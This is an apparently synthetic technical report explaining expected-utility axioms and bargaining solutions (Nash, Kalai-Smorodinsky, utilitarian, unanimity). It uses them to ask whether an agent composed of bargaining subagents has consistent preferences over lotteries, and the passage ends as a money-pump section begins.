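# Whether a composite agent made of bargaining subagents has consistent preferences over lotteries

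## What it means for preferences over lotteries to be consistent

A composite agent, such as a couple or a firm, is made of parts that want different things, and its choices are whatever the parts agree on. The standard test of whether an agent's choices under risk are consistent is a set of four conditions, or axioms, that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944 with a single decision-maker in mind. It is far from obvious that an agent made of several bargaining parts can pass this test, and even a very small example raises doubt.

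Two people equally want the one spare ticket to a concert, which they can neither split nor share. After some discussion, they agree to toss a coin for it. If we treat the pair as one agent, that agent could have given the ticket to either person outright, but it chose a gamble that must end in one of those same two outcomes. So the pair seems to prefer the toss to either sure outcome. In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2023) replaces the pair with an arbitrator and concludes that no arbitrator who satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) axioms could have that preference.

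### Lotteries, mixtures and utilities

A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, where the probabilities add up to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of a 0.5 chance of $100, a 0.3 chance of $300 and a 0.2 chance of $200. A sure option is a lottery that gives one outcome with probability 1.

Lotteries can be prizes in other lotteries. The mixture pL + (1 − p)M gives the agent lottery L with probability p and lottery M otherwise. For example, an equal mixture of a sure $100 and a fair coin toss for $100 or nothing gives a 75% chance of $100 and a 25% chance of nothing. Decision theorists treat the two-stage gamble and its one-stage equivalent as the same lottery. This assumes that the agent doesn't care about the number of stages, which is false of someone who enjoys the suspense of an extra one.

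A utility function u assigns a number to each outcome. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

If utility happened to equal dollars, the lottery above would have an expected utility of 50 + 90 + 40 = 180.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses three holiday destinations to show how preferences over lotteries determine utilities. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Amsterdam is assigned a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. Bangkok's utility is then the chance of Cardiff in the gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam that the traveller finds exactly as good as Bangkok. If that gamble gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4.

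The endpoints were arbitrary. If Amsterdam were 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would be 4, still three quarters of the way up. Replacing u with a·u + b, for any positive a and any b, preserves the ranking of every lottery, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which day is hotter. Other changes can alter the ranking. For example, squaring the original numbers lowers Bangkok to 9/16 but leaves the matching gamble at 3/4, so the numbers no longer represent the traveller's indifference between the two.

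These numbers come from choices among gambles and need not measure how much anybody enjoys anything. The forum essay *On The Independence Axiom* fairly criticizes economists for using the word "utility" for both. Each agent's scale can also be stretched independently of the others. Two travellers can have identical utilities for the three cities even though one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other merely considers it the least bad of the three. Anyone who wants to add up the utilities of two subagents therefore has to pick an exchange rate between them, and nothing in either subagent's preferences determines it.

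### The four axioms

The notation L ≽ M means that the agent likes L at least as much as M, L ≻ M means that it strictly prefers L, and L ∼ M means that it is indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the axioms as conditions on this ranking for all lotteries L, M and N.

- *Completeness*: L ≽ M or M ≽ L (or both). The traveller can rank Cardiff against Bangkok, or call them level, and never just has no answer.
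- *Transitivity*: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N. A traveller who likes Cardiff at least as well as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as well as Amsterdam, likes Cardiff at least as well as Amsterdam.
- *Continuity*: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then for some probability p, M ∼ pL + (1 − p)N. People who cross a street to pick up a $10 bill accept a minuscule chance of death for $10, so even death is not too bad to appear in an acceptable gamble.
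- *Independence*: for any p above 0 and up to 1, L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N. If the traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, then a coin toss between Cardiff and staying at home beats a coin toss between Bangkok and staying at home.

A composite agent can violate continuity. Suppose it has two subagents, and the second's preferences count only when the first is indifferent. Let X = (1, 0), Y = (0, 1) and Z = (0, 0), where each pair lists the first subagent's utility and then the second's. The composite prefers X to Y and Y to Z. Now consider a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. If p is above 0, however small, the composite prefers the lottery to Y, because the first subagent's expected utility is p from the lottery and 0 from Y. If p is 0, the lottery is just Z, which the composite ranks below Y. Continuity requires some p at which the composite is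 indifferent between the lottery and Y, and no such p exists.

Independence is the axiom people dispute. The argument for it is that only one branch of a mixture happens. If the branch with N comes up, the agent gets the same thing whichever mixture it chose. If the other branch comes up, the agent gets L or M, and it already knows which it prefers. N doesn't happen in that case, so according to this argument it should make no difference to the choice.

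And yet people violate it regularly. The French economist Maurice Allais described the best-known case in 1953, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with a hundred numbered tickets, one of which an organiser draws at random:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $0 | $2500 | $2400 |
| Gamble 2 | $2400 | $2400 | $2400 |
| Gamble 3 | $0 | $2500 | $0 |
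| Gamble 4 | $2400 | $2400 | $0 |

Many people choose gamble 2 over gamble 1, because it is a sure thing, and gamble 3 over gamble 4, because they will probably get nothing anyway and may as well try for the larger sum. But within each pair the last column is the same for both gambles, and without that column gamble 1 is identical to gamble 3 and gamble 2 to gamble 4. No utility function fits both choices. Preferring gamble 2 to gamble 1 requires

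0.34·u($2400) > 0.33·u($2500) + 0.01·u($0),

and preferring gamble 3 to gamble 4 requires the same inequality the other way round.

Some people conclude that the independence axiom is at fault. *On The Independence Axiom* likens it to Euclid's parallel postulate, which geometers eventually dropped without contradiction, and defends agents who violate independence but stick to plans they made in advance. That defence depends on how an agent behaves over a sequence of choices. For now, "consistent" can simply mean that a set of preferences satisfies all four axioms. This definition leaves open whether an agent that fails them has made a mistake.

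### The theorem, and why an average cannot beat its best term

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that the four axioms together are equivalent to maximising expected utility. Take a finite set of outcomes and an agent with preferences over all the lotteries on them. The preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that

L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M),

and any other function that does the same job is a rescaling a·u + b.

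The proof applies the idea of the holiday example on a larger scale. The worst outcome gets utility 0 and the best gets utility 1. By continuity, each outcome in between is exactly as good as some gamble on the best and the worst, and its utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. Independence then lets us replace every outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble without changing the ranking. Each lottery reduces to an overall chance of the best outcome, which is its expected utility.

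Every agent that maximises expected utility satisfies all four axioms, so one violation of any axiom shows that no utility function fits the agent. This makes testing practical, because nobody has to check utility functions one by one.

Now the coin. Let x* be the outcome in lottery L with the highest utility. Replacing every other outcome's utility by u(x*) can only raise the total, so

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ) ≤ p₁u(x*) + … + pₙu(x*) = u(x*).

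An average cannot exceed its largest term, so a VNM agent never strictly prefers a lottery to every outcome in it. Peitler makes this an explicit requirement on group decisions, under the name "no benefit of randomization". Suppose the pair assigns 0.7 to the first person getting the ticket and 0.4 to the second person getting it. A fair coin toss between them is then worth 0.55, and the pair should give the ticket to the first person. If both outcomes are worth 0.7, so is the toss, and the pair should be indifferent between tossing the coin and choosing either person directly.

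The pair's preference is stranger than the ones Allais described, because the pair ranks a gamble above its best prize, which somebody who chooses gambles 2 and 3 never does. The preference also violates betweenness, a weaker axiom that some theorists keep when they give up independence. Under betweenness, an agent that is indifferent between two lotteries finds any mixture of them equally good. The pair has no reason to favour one person over the other, so by betweenness it should find the toss only as good as an outright gift.

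One can reply that the pair does gain fair treatment from the toss. Peitler takes the point seriously. The loser of a public toss may feel better than someone the arbitrator passed over, and the winner may feel better about winning. But then "losing after a fair toss" and "losing with no toss" are different outcomes with different utilities, and a VNM agent can prefer the first. To remove this effect, Peitler asks the reader to imagine a coin tossed in secret. An indifferent arbitrator might also toss a coin to break the tie, and a group that distrusts its arbitrator might insist on a toss, but neither case involves a strict preference for the gamble itself. Redescribing outcomes is legitimate when the people involved care about the procedure, but it needs limits, because anyone who may write every feature of a choice into its outcomes can make any behaviour look consistent.

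### What counts as a composite agent

A subagent is part of a larger agent and maximises the expected value of its own utility function. A composite agent is an agent whose choices result from what its subagents agree on. A couple choosing where to live fits this definition, as does a firm whose owners disagree about risk. An AI system would also fit if two other AI systems bargained over what it should do and then built it to act for them both. The most speculative case is a divided mind. A smoker who wants to quit and also wants a cigarette can easily be described as two subagents, and philosophers and AI researchers have proposed for decades that minds consist of smaller agents.

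Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, count a group as one agent when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. By this behavioural standard, a couple can have preferences even if all it has is a procedure for settling arguments. Their leading example is the actor-critic system, a common design in machine learning. The actor picks actions to maximise the reward that the critic predicts, and the critic is trained only to make accurate predictions. Neither part maximises the actual reward, but the whole system behaves as if it did, which shows that a consistent whole can have a goal that none of its parts has.

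Jørgensen and colleagues also point out that any behaviour maximises a constant utility function, one that gives every outcome the same number, because all outcomes are then tied for best. A test that can rule anything out therefore needs strict preferences. The pair with the ticket seems to have one, since the two would presumably still toss the coin if using it cost them a cent, and an indifferent agent would not pay.

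Whether each subagent is consistent and whether the composite is consistent are separate questions. *Cartesian Frames* (2021), a mathematical framework in which several agents combine into a "superagent", lets us apply the same standard of rationality separately to the members and to the group. This report assumes that each subagent is consistent. In the ticket case, each person gives winning a utility of 1 and losing a utility of 0, and so values the toss at 1/2, which lies between the two as consistency requires. Both people satisfy every axiom, but the pair still appears to break one. The lottery specifies its probabilities, so this doesn't come from disagreement about facts. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) allows such disagreement by giving each subagent its own beliefs as well as its own utilities.

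The composite's preferences have to be inferred from its choices. It prefers L to M if the subagents agree on L when both are on the menu, the set of options available to them. Testing whether these preferences are consistent therefore starts with the subagents' utilities and the bargain those utilities lead to. The first test is completeness, for groups in which any member can veto a change. The next is transitivity, which requires comparing choices from different menus, and the last is independence, which uses the coin again.

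## Describe the subagents and compute their bargain

Before running any of these tests, we need to know what the subagents would agree on. Economists call this the bargaining problem, and *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) introduced the usual way of setting it up. Nash assumed two highly rational people who know each other's tastes exactly and bargain equally well. Few pairs of people fit this description, but the idealisation lets us calculate the bargain.

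### Setting up the problem

Suppose Ana and Ben have to choose where to live. Ana's first choice is a city, P, and Ben's is a farm, R. They both quite like a small town, Q. If they can't agree, they will stay in their current flat.

The first step is to write down each subagent's utility function, using the method from the holiday example. The flat gets a utility of 0 and each person's favourite gets 1. Ana finds the town exactly as good as an 80% chance of the city and a 20% chance of the flat, so her utility for the town is 0.8. Ben's, found the same way, is 0.6. Each thinks the other's favourite is exactly as bad as the flat.

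Next, list the options as pairs of utilities, with Ana's first:

P = (1, 0), Q = (0.8, 0.6), R = (0, 1)

The two people can also choose any lottery over these options. A coin toss between P and R gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, and on a graph the pair (0.5, 0.5) lies halfway between P and R. The lotteries over any two options fill in the straight line between them. The set of reachable pairs is therefore convex, meaning it contains the whole line between any two of its points. The Pareto frontier, where neither person can gain without the other losing, consists of the straight line from P to Q and the straight line from Q to R. The coin toss between P and R is not on the frontier, because both people would rather have Q.

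The fourth step is to fix the disagreement point, the utilities the subagents get if they fail to agree. For Ana and Ben, this is the flat, which gives them utilities (0, 0). The last step is to choose a rule that selects one of the reachable utility pairs.

### Why the utilities have to come from gambles

Ana and Ben's rankings of the three places would be much easier to find out than their preferences over gambles, but rankings alone give a bargaining rule too little information. *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries* (de Clippel, 2009) recounts the economist Lloyd Shapley's 1969 proof that no rule for choosing a utility pair can meet all three of these conditions: it wastes nothing, it leaves both parties better off than disagreement would, and it gives the same answer whenever the utilities express the same rankings.

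A two-person example shows why. Suppose the reachable pairs are all those that add up to at most 1, with the disagreement point at (0, 0), and that a rule picks the frontier point (x, 1 − x). Squaring Ana's utilities and replacing each of Ben's utilities b with 1 − (1 − b)² changes neither person's ranking. The point (x, 1 − x) becomes (x², 1 − x²), but the set as a whole is unchanged. A rule that depends only on the set must pick the same point again, so x must equal x². That happens only when x is 0 or 1, where one person gains nothing.

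This argument fails once lotteries are included, because squaring Ana's utilities would misstate her preferences over gambles, as with the holiday destinations. Webb (2010) explains in *Agreeing to Spin the Subjective Roulette Wheel* that this is why theorists routinely add lotteries even to a problem like splitting £100, where nobody intends to gamble.

In some bargains, the players' attitudes to risk don't affect their utilities. When two people compete for a single prize, such as the concert ticket, each cares only about increasing their own chance of getting it. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) describes similar laboratory games, in which two players divide up the tickets for a pair of lotteries, each with its own cash prize. A player who gets 40% of the tickets has a utility of 0.4, however cautious the player is and however large the prize. Attitudes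 to risk do matter in Ana and Ben's problem, because they determine Q's utilities of 0.8 and 0.6.

De Clippel worries more generally that a utility graph leaves out too much. In one of his examples, two risk-neutral people share up to $4. In another, two people share four apples and four bananas. One of them cares only about the total number of fruits, while the other wants a balanced mixture. Both problems produce the same graph, so any rule that uses only the graph must give the same pair of utilities in both. An equal split of the money is natural, but it's much less clear that the people sharing fruit are in symmetric positions. De Clippel shows that Nash's conclusions still hold if we start from the goods themselves and add the mild requirement that preferences over unavailable outcomes make no difference.

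### Nash's rule and the disagreement point

Write a and b for Ana's and Ben's expected utilities, and (a₀, b₀) for the disagreement point. Nash's rule picks the reachable pair, with neither person below the disagreement point, that maximises the product of their gains:

(a − a₀)(b − b₀)

This is the Nash product. It is 0 at P, 0.48 at Q and 0 at R. A lottery that gives Q with probability t and R otherwise has a product of 0.8t(1 − 0.4t), which rises until t reaches 1. Among mixtures of P and Q, the product is also highest at Q itself, so Ana and Ben move to the town. For the concert ticket, by contrast, the product is p(1 − p), where p is one person's chance of winning, and it is highest at p = 1/2, the coin toss.

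Nash justified the product rule by starting from four conditions on the agreement and proving that only this rule satisfies them all.

- *Pareto optimality*: no other reachable pair is better for both people.
- *Symmetry*: if the graph looks the same after the two people swap places, they get equal utilities.
- *Invariance*: rescaling either person's utility function doesn't change the agreement.
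- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if some options disappear but the agreed one is still there, the agreement stands.

The last condition, despite its name, is different from the VNM independence axiom, which is about mixing lotteries.

The proof for Ana and Ben starts by dividing Ana's utilities by 0.8 and Ben's by 0.6. That turns Q into (1, 1), P into (1.25, 0) and R into (0, 1.67), and every reachable pair adds up to at most 2. If the couple could reach every non-negative pair adding up to at most 2, the set would be symmetric, so by symmetry and Pareto optimality they would agree on (1, 1). Removing the pairs they can't actually reach leaves (1, 1) available, so it is still the agreement. By invariance, we can undo the rescaling and conclude that they choose Q. The method works for any convex set. If some reachable pair added up to more than 2, mixing a little of it with (1,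 1) would produce a higher product, so (1, 1) would not have been the maximum.

*Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) shows that one can replace Pareto optimality with the requirement that both parties gain from the agreement and still get the same result.

The choice of disagreement point can matter as much as the choice of rule. Suppose Ben's brother offers him a spare room worth 0.7 to Ben, while Ana would still be left with the flat if they disagreed. The disagreement point is now (0, 0.7), and Ben would rather leave than move to the town. The product for mixtures of Q and R becomes 0.8t(0.3 − 0.4t), which is largest at t = 3/8, so the couple agree on a lottery with a 3/8 chance of the town and a 5/8 chance of the farm. Ana's expected utility falls from 0.8 to 0.3, although her tastes and the three places have not changed.

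In his original model, Nash assumed that neither party could affect the other without consent, so disagreement meant no cooperation. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), he extended the theory to parties who can threaten each other. The disagreement point then depends on what each would do if the talks failed.

If one party has more bargaining power, we can drop symmetry and maximise

(a − a₀)ʷ(b − b₀)¹⁻ʷ

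where w is a number between 0 and 1 that measures Ana's power. This is the weighted Nash rule, and w = 1/2 gives back the original. In the example, with the flat as the disagreement point again, the couple choose Q for every w from 0.4 to 0.8. Ana has to be very powerful to do any better. At w = 0.9, they toss a coin between the city and the town, which gives (0.9, 0.3).

### Equal fractions and equal gains

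An awkward consequence of Nash's independence condition is that gaining an option can make one person worse off. Suppose the couple's options were the city, the farm and a suburb worth (0.7, 0.7). They would choose the suburb. If a house worth (1, 0.6) then came up for sale, they would buy it under Nash's rule. Ben would fall from 0.7 to 0.6, although the couple lost no options and neither person's best possible outcome changed.

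Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different solution by keeping Pareto optimality, symmetry and invariance but replacing independence of irrelevant alternatives with monotonicity. In its usual restricted form, monotonicity requires that nobody loses when the set of reachable pairs grows and each party's best possible utility stays the same. Rachmilevitch explains in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* that Nash's rule is the only one that satisfies the three shared axioms and independence, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's is the only one that satisfies those three and monotonicity.

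To apply their rule, let a₁ be the most Ana could get from any agreement that leaves Ben no worse off than disagreement, and let b₁ be the most Ben could get in the same way. The rule gives both people the same fraction of their greatest possible gain, and makes that fraction as large as it can be:

(a − a₀)/(a₁ − a₀) = (b − b₀)/(b₁ − b₀)

On a graph, this is the furthest reachable point on the line from the disagreement point to the ideal point (a₁, b₁). With P, Q and R, the ideal point is (1, 1), so we need a = b. Ana is ahead at Q, so we mix in some R. If t is the probability of Q, then a = 0.8t and b = 1 − 0.4t, which are equal when t = 5/6. The couple therefore agree on a lottery with a 5/6 chance of the town and a 1/6 chance of the farm, which gives each an expected utility of 2/3. Compared with Q, Ana loses 0.133 and Ben gains half as much.

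The fractions depend on each subagent's best option, so removing an option that nobody chose can change the agreement. With three or more subagents, the rule can also reject an option that is better for one subagent and no worse for the others. Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018), in *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution*, give an example with a disagreement point of (0, 0, 0) and the options (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0.6, 0.6, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.6, 0.6). Equal fractions require the last of these, although (0.6, 0.6, 0.7) would give the third subagent more. They instead maximise the utility of the worst-off subagent first, then that of the next worst-off, and so on. For two subagents, this gives the same answer as Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule.

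A simpler idea is to equalise the gains themselves:

a − a₀ = b − b₀

again with both as large as possible. Since Ana's and Ben's best options both have a utility of 1, the equal-gains rule also gives (2/3, 2/3). But here the agreement depends on how we scaled the utilities. If we had given the farm a utility of 3 for Ben instead of 1, and the town 1.8, his preferences would be no different, but equal gains would now require a coin toss between the city and the town. Ben would have moved from 2/3 to 0.3 on his original scale.

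The equal-gains rule needs an exchange rate between the subagents' utilities. Webb finds such comparisons highly questionable, and treats the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule as a version of equal gains that avoids them. But equal gains satisfies a stronger kind of monotonicity, without the proviso about best options. *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games* (Samet and Kalai, 1985) extends the rule to groups of any size and shows that, given some other weak axioms, rules of this family are the only monotonic ones.

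### Adding the utilities up

The remaining rule maximises a sum. The raw version is a + b, which is 1 at P, 1.4 at Q and 1 at R. A lottery's sum is an average of these, so no lottery can beat Q. Like equal gains, the raw sum needs Ana's and Ben's utilities to be on a common scale. Tripling Ben's utilities has the same effect as giving him three times Ana's weight, and the couple then choose the farm.

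The relative utilitarian rule removes this dependence by first rescaling each subagent's utility to run from 0 at the disagreement point to 1 at its best option:

(a − a₀)/(a₁ − a₀) + (b − b₀)/(b₁ − b₀)

This also selects Q, because Ana's and Ben's utilities already run from 0 to 1. Peitler, who favours the relative rule for arbitrators, derives both sums from axioms. Both sums satisfy Pareto optimality, a weak form of symmetry and two conditions on randomisation. The raw sum also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, but not invariance. The relative sum satisfies invariance, but it satisfies independence only when removing options leaves everyone's best possible utility unchanged.

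Which sum is appropriate depends on whether the original numbers can be compared across people. In Peitler's example, one person values an item at $100 and another values it at $50. If dollars are a fair common measure, maximizing the raw sum sensibly gives the item to the person who values it more. The relative rule rescales both values to 1, so it is indifferent about who gets the item.

Here are the results together, with a column for what happens if we triple Ben's utilities:

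| Rule | Agreement | Utilities | After tripling Ben's utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Q | (0.8, 0.6) | No change |
| Weighted Nash, w from 0.4 to 0.8 | Q | (0.8, 0.6) | No change |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 5/6 Q, 1/6 R | (2/3, 2/3) | No change |
| Equal gains | 5/6 Q, 1/6 R | (2/3, 2/3) | 1/2 P, 1/2 Q |
| Raw sum | Q | (0.8, 0.6) | R |
| Relative utilitarian | Q | (0.8, 0.6) | No change |

Tripling Ben's utilities hurts him under equal gains, where he then counts as already having a lot, but helps him under the raw sum, where he counts as benefiting a lot.

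Nash's rule and the raw sum give the same answer about Q, but they often differ. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter nine small objects. Under his rule, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60 and the sum is 17. If Bill kept the ball, which is worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack, the gains would be 14 and 4. The sum would rise to 18, but the product would fall to 56. Nash's rule gives the smaller total because each unit counts proportionally more for Jack, whose gain is smaller.

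### How risk aversion changes the bargain

Suppose Ana and Ben have one unit of money to divide, and get nothing if they disagree. Ana's utility for a share of x is x. Ben's utility for the remaining 1 − x is √(1 − x), which makes him risk-averse. He would swap a sure half for a gamble on the whole unit only if the chance of winning was at least 71%, whereas Ana would do so at 50%.

The Nash product x√(1 − x) is largest at x = 2/3, so Ana gets 2/3 of the money and Ben gets 1/3. At an equal split, moving a little money to Ana raises her utility at a proportional rate of 1/x = 2 and lowers Ben's at a proportional rate of 1/(2(1 − x)) = 1, so the product rises. It keeps rising until the two rates are equal at x = 2/3, where both are 1.5.

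The other rules also give Ben less than half. He gets about 0.38 under Kalai-Smorodinsky and equal gains, and 1/4 under both sums. Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved in 1981 that under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, making one party more risk-averse always helps the opponent when the agreements are riskless.

It is a bit strange that Ben's attitude to gambles matters, since the agreement is a fixed division of money. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, discuss Roth's explanation that Ben settles for less because he is afraid the talks will break down. They point out that the model doesn't include the probability of a breakdown, so it is doubtful that the model supports this explanation. They also describe an even odder case. If both parties love risk, Nash's rule gives each of them a 50% chance of the whole unit, regardless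 of how much either one loves risk, even though the outcome is now a real gamble.

Volij and Winter avoid the puzzle by using a theory of choice in which risk aversion affects how people weigh probabilities, not how they value money. Two risk-averse people then divide the unit the same way no matter how risk-averse they are. But the subagents themselves no longer satisfy the VNM axioms.

Standard theory offers some support for Roth's story. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, find that the disadvantage comes from aversion to gambles that include breakdown or something nearly as bad. For any bargainer, they can construct another who is more cautious about every other gamble yet gets a better deal against every opponent. So a subagent that seems cautious in ordinary choices won't necessarily do badly in a bargain.

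Risk aversion usually puts a party at a disadvantage in bargaining, but it can help when the agreements are themselves risky. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, consider agreements that might leave a party worse off than disagreement would. A cautious party will accept such a deal only on better terms, and these can outweigh the usual disadvantage.

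For instance, suppose Ben has one unit of savings, and Ana asks him to invest it in a business she will run. Half the time the business fails and both get nothing. Otherwise it yields 15 units, which they divide as agreed in advance. If they don't agree, Ben keeps his one unit and Ana gets nothing. Let s be Ben's share of a success. If both are risk-neutral, the Nash product is ½(15 − s)(½s − 1), which is largest when s is 8.5. If Ben instead has square-root utility, the product is ½(15 − s)(½√s − 1), which is largest when s is 9, so being risk-averse raises his share by half a unit.

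Risk aversion doesn't always help Ben. If a success yields 32 units, he gets 17 if he is risk-neutral and 16 if he is risk-averse. The potential loss is the same as before, but it is now small compared with the amount to be divided, so risk aversion hurts him, as it usually does. Roth and Rothblum work out the general conditions under which risk aversion helps, hurts or makes no difference, provided that the outcome of disagreement is certain.

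*Risk Aversion in Bargaining* (Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker, 1988) tested these predictions in three experiments. The results supported the theory, including the exception for agreements that might turn out worse than disagreement, although risk aversion may have had fairly small effects at the stakes used.

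## Check completeness: subagents who can veto

A bargaining rule always produces an agreement, but many groups have no such rule. They keep the status quo until someone proposes a change that nobody objects to. A group like this is the simplest kind of composite agent, and its preferences can be incomplete.

### Ranking lotteries by unanimity

Suppose a composite ranks lotteries as follows:

L ≽ M exactly when EUᵢ(L) ≥ EUᵢ(M) for every subagent i

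The composite agent strictly prefers L if no subagent would be worse off with L and at least one strictly prefers it. Ana and Ben would therefore leave their flat for the city, the town or the farm, since neither would be worse off in any of the three. But once they live in one of these places, they are stuck there, because Ana vetoes any move towards the farm and Ben vetoes any move towards the city.

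This ranking is transitive. If every subagent likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, then every subagent likes L at least as much as N. It also satisfies independence, because mixing both lotteries with N only shrinks the difference between them:

EUᵢ(pL + (1 − p)N) − EUᵢ(pM + (1 − p)N) = p(EUᵢ(L) − EUᵢ(M))

As p is positive, no subagent changes sides.

The ranking is incomplete. Suppose Ana and Ben have settled on the coin toss between the city and the farm, worth 0.5 to each. They would both accept the town instead. They would also accept a lottery between the town and the city if the chance of the town was at least 5/6, since Ben would object to anything lower. For a lottery between the town and the farm, Ana would insist on at least a 5/8 chance of the town. They can't rank the toss against any of the other lotteries on the frontier. Disagreement becomes more likely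 with more subagents. If the tastes of n subagents are unrelated, the chance that they all rank two random options the same way is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which is 1/2 for two subagents and 1/512 for ten.

Requiring unanimity avoids the puzzle about the concert ticket. The pair no longer prefers the coin toss to giving one person the ticket outright, because that person objects to the toss. But the pair now has no preference among the options, so unanimity doesn't determine who gets the ticket.

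### A gamble that everyone wants and someone will regret

Unanimity also has the odd consequence that a lottery can look better than doing nothing even when none of its outcomes is preferred to doing nothing. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) describes a consumer who wants more apples and more oranges but has no settled exchange rate between them. The consumer can keep what they have, (0, 0), or toss a coin. On heads they gain four apples and lose two oranges, (4, −2), and on tails they lose two apples and gain four oranges, (−2, 4). The toss gives them an average of one extra apple and one extra orange, so it looks better than doing nothing, yet they don't prefer either outcome to doing nothing.

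The same thing happens if we read the numbers as the utilities of two subagents. Both vote for the toss, which has an expected utility of 1 for each of them, but whichever way the coin lands, one of them gets −2 and wishes it had vetoed the toss.

Lederman thinks the consumer should not prefer the toss, because they will take home only one of its outcomes. He proposes an axiom called Negative Dominance, which requires that an agent who strictly prefers L to M also strictly prefer some outcome of L to some outcome of M. Every plausible theory with complete preferences satisfies this. Lederman proves that it conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of outcomes, and he develops a theory that gives up independence. In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody finds a similar conflict between transitivity and the principle that you shouldn't disprefer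 an option that never does worse than its rival. Unanimity keeps independence and transitivity, so it must violate both Negative Dominance and Doody's principle.

For a group, this seems an acceptable drawback. Each subagent expects to gain from the toss, and banning it would leave both with 0. But the toss is only worth having if the loser can't veto the result afterwards.

### Any agent that lacks only completeness looks like a committee

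Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves called completeness "very dubious", and the game theorist Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that it was hard to accept even as an ideal (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021, *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*).

In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok worked out what an agent looks like if it satisfies the other axioms. Their expected multi-utility theorem, which Leonetti (2022) states and extends in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, concerns rankings that are transitive, continuous and independent, and that count every lottery as at least as good as itself. A ranking has these properties if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that

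L ≽ M exactly when E_L[u] ≥ E_M[u] for every u in U

where E_L[u] is the expected value of u under lottery L. If U contains only one function, this is the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem again. If it contains several that disagree, the agent behaves like a committee in which every member has a veto.

For a finite set of outcomes, the proof has a simple geometric idea. Moving from M to L changes the probability of each outcome, and we can write these changes as a list of numbers. By independence, whether the move is an improvement depends only on the direction of that list, not on its length or on where the agent started. By transitivity, two improvements in a row make an improvement. So the improving directions form a convex cone, a shape that contains every sum and every positive multiple of its members. Continuity ensures that the cone includes its own boundary. A cone like this is exactly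 the set of directions that satisfy some collection of linear inequalities, and each inequality has the form

u(x₁)·(change in p₁) + … + u(xₙ)·(change in pₙ) ≥ 0

which just means that the move doesn't lower the expected value of u.

Continuity has to be weaker here than in the original axioms, which require indifference between a middle-ranked option and some mixture of the options above and below it. Ana and Ben like the town at least as much as a half chance of the city (and otherwise the flat), and they like that gamble at least as much as the flat. The three options are worth (0.8, 0.6), (0.5, 0) and (0, 0) to Ana and Ben respectively. No mixture of the town and the flat gives Ana 0.5 and Ben 0, so the couple aren't indifferent between the gamble and any such mixture. The theorem requires only that if a preference holds for every lottery in a converging sequence, it also holds in the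 limit. Leonetti shows that, for lotteries with finitely many possible prizes, the theorem extends to countably infinite sets of outcomes but can fail for uncountable ones.

The set U is unique apart from changes that don't affect any vote. We can rescale each member's utility function. We can also add a member whose utility is a weighted sum of the others', since that member never objects to a move that everyone else accepts. The theorem doesn't show that there really are separate members, since U could instead describe a single person who is unsure about their own future tastes, an interpretation Leonetti also mentions.

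A committee's preferences become complete when its members agree how to weigh their utilities against one another, which they can do a few people at a time. Baucells and Samet (2018), in *Coalition preferences with individual prospects*, assume that whenever two separate subgroups agree about a pair of lotteries, the combined group agrees with them. They also assume that each member has some pair of lotteries that only that member cares about. Under these assumptions, if two overlapping subgroups both have complete preferences, so does their union, and it ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. For example, if Ana and Ben agree that one unit of Ana's utility counts as much as two of Ben's, and Ben and Carla agree that their units count equally, then one of Ana's units must count as much as two of Carla's. A group of n people needs only n − 1 such pairwise agreements,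 provided that they link everyone together.

### Why nobody can exploit a committee with vetoes

In theory, we can easily exploit someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A by charging them a little for each swap around the cycle until they run out of money. This is a money pump, and arguments of this kind are a popular reason for thinking that a sensible agent must have a utility function.

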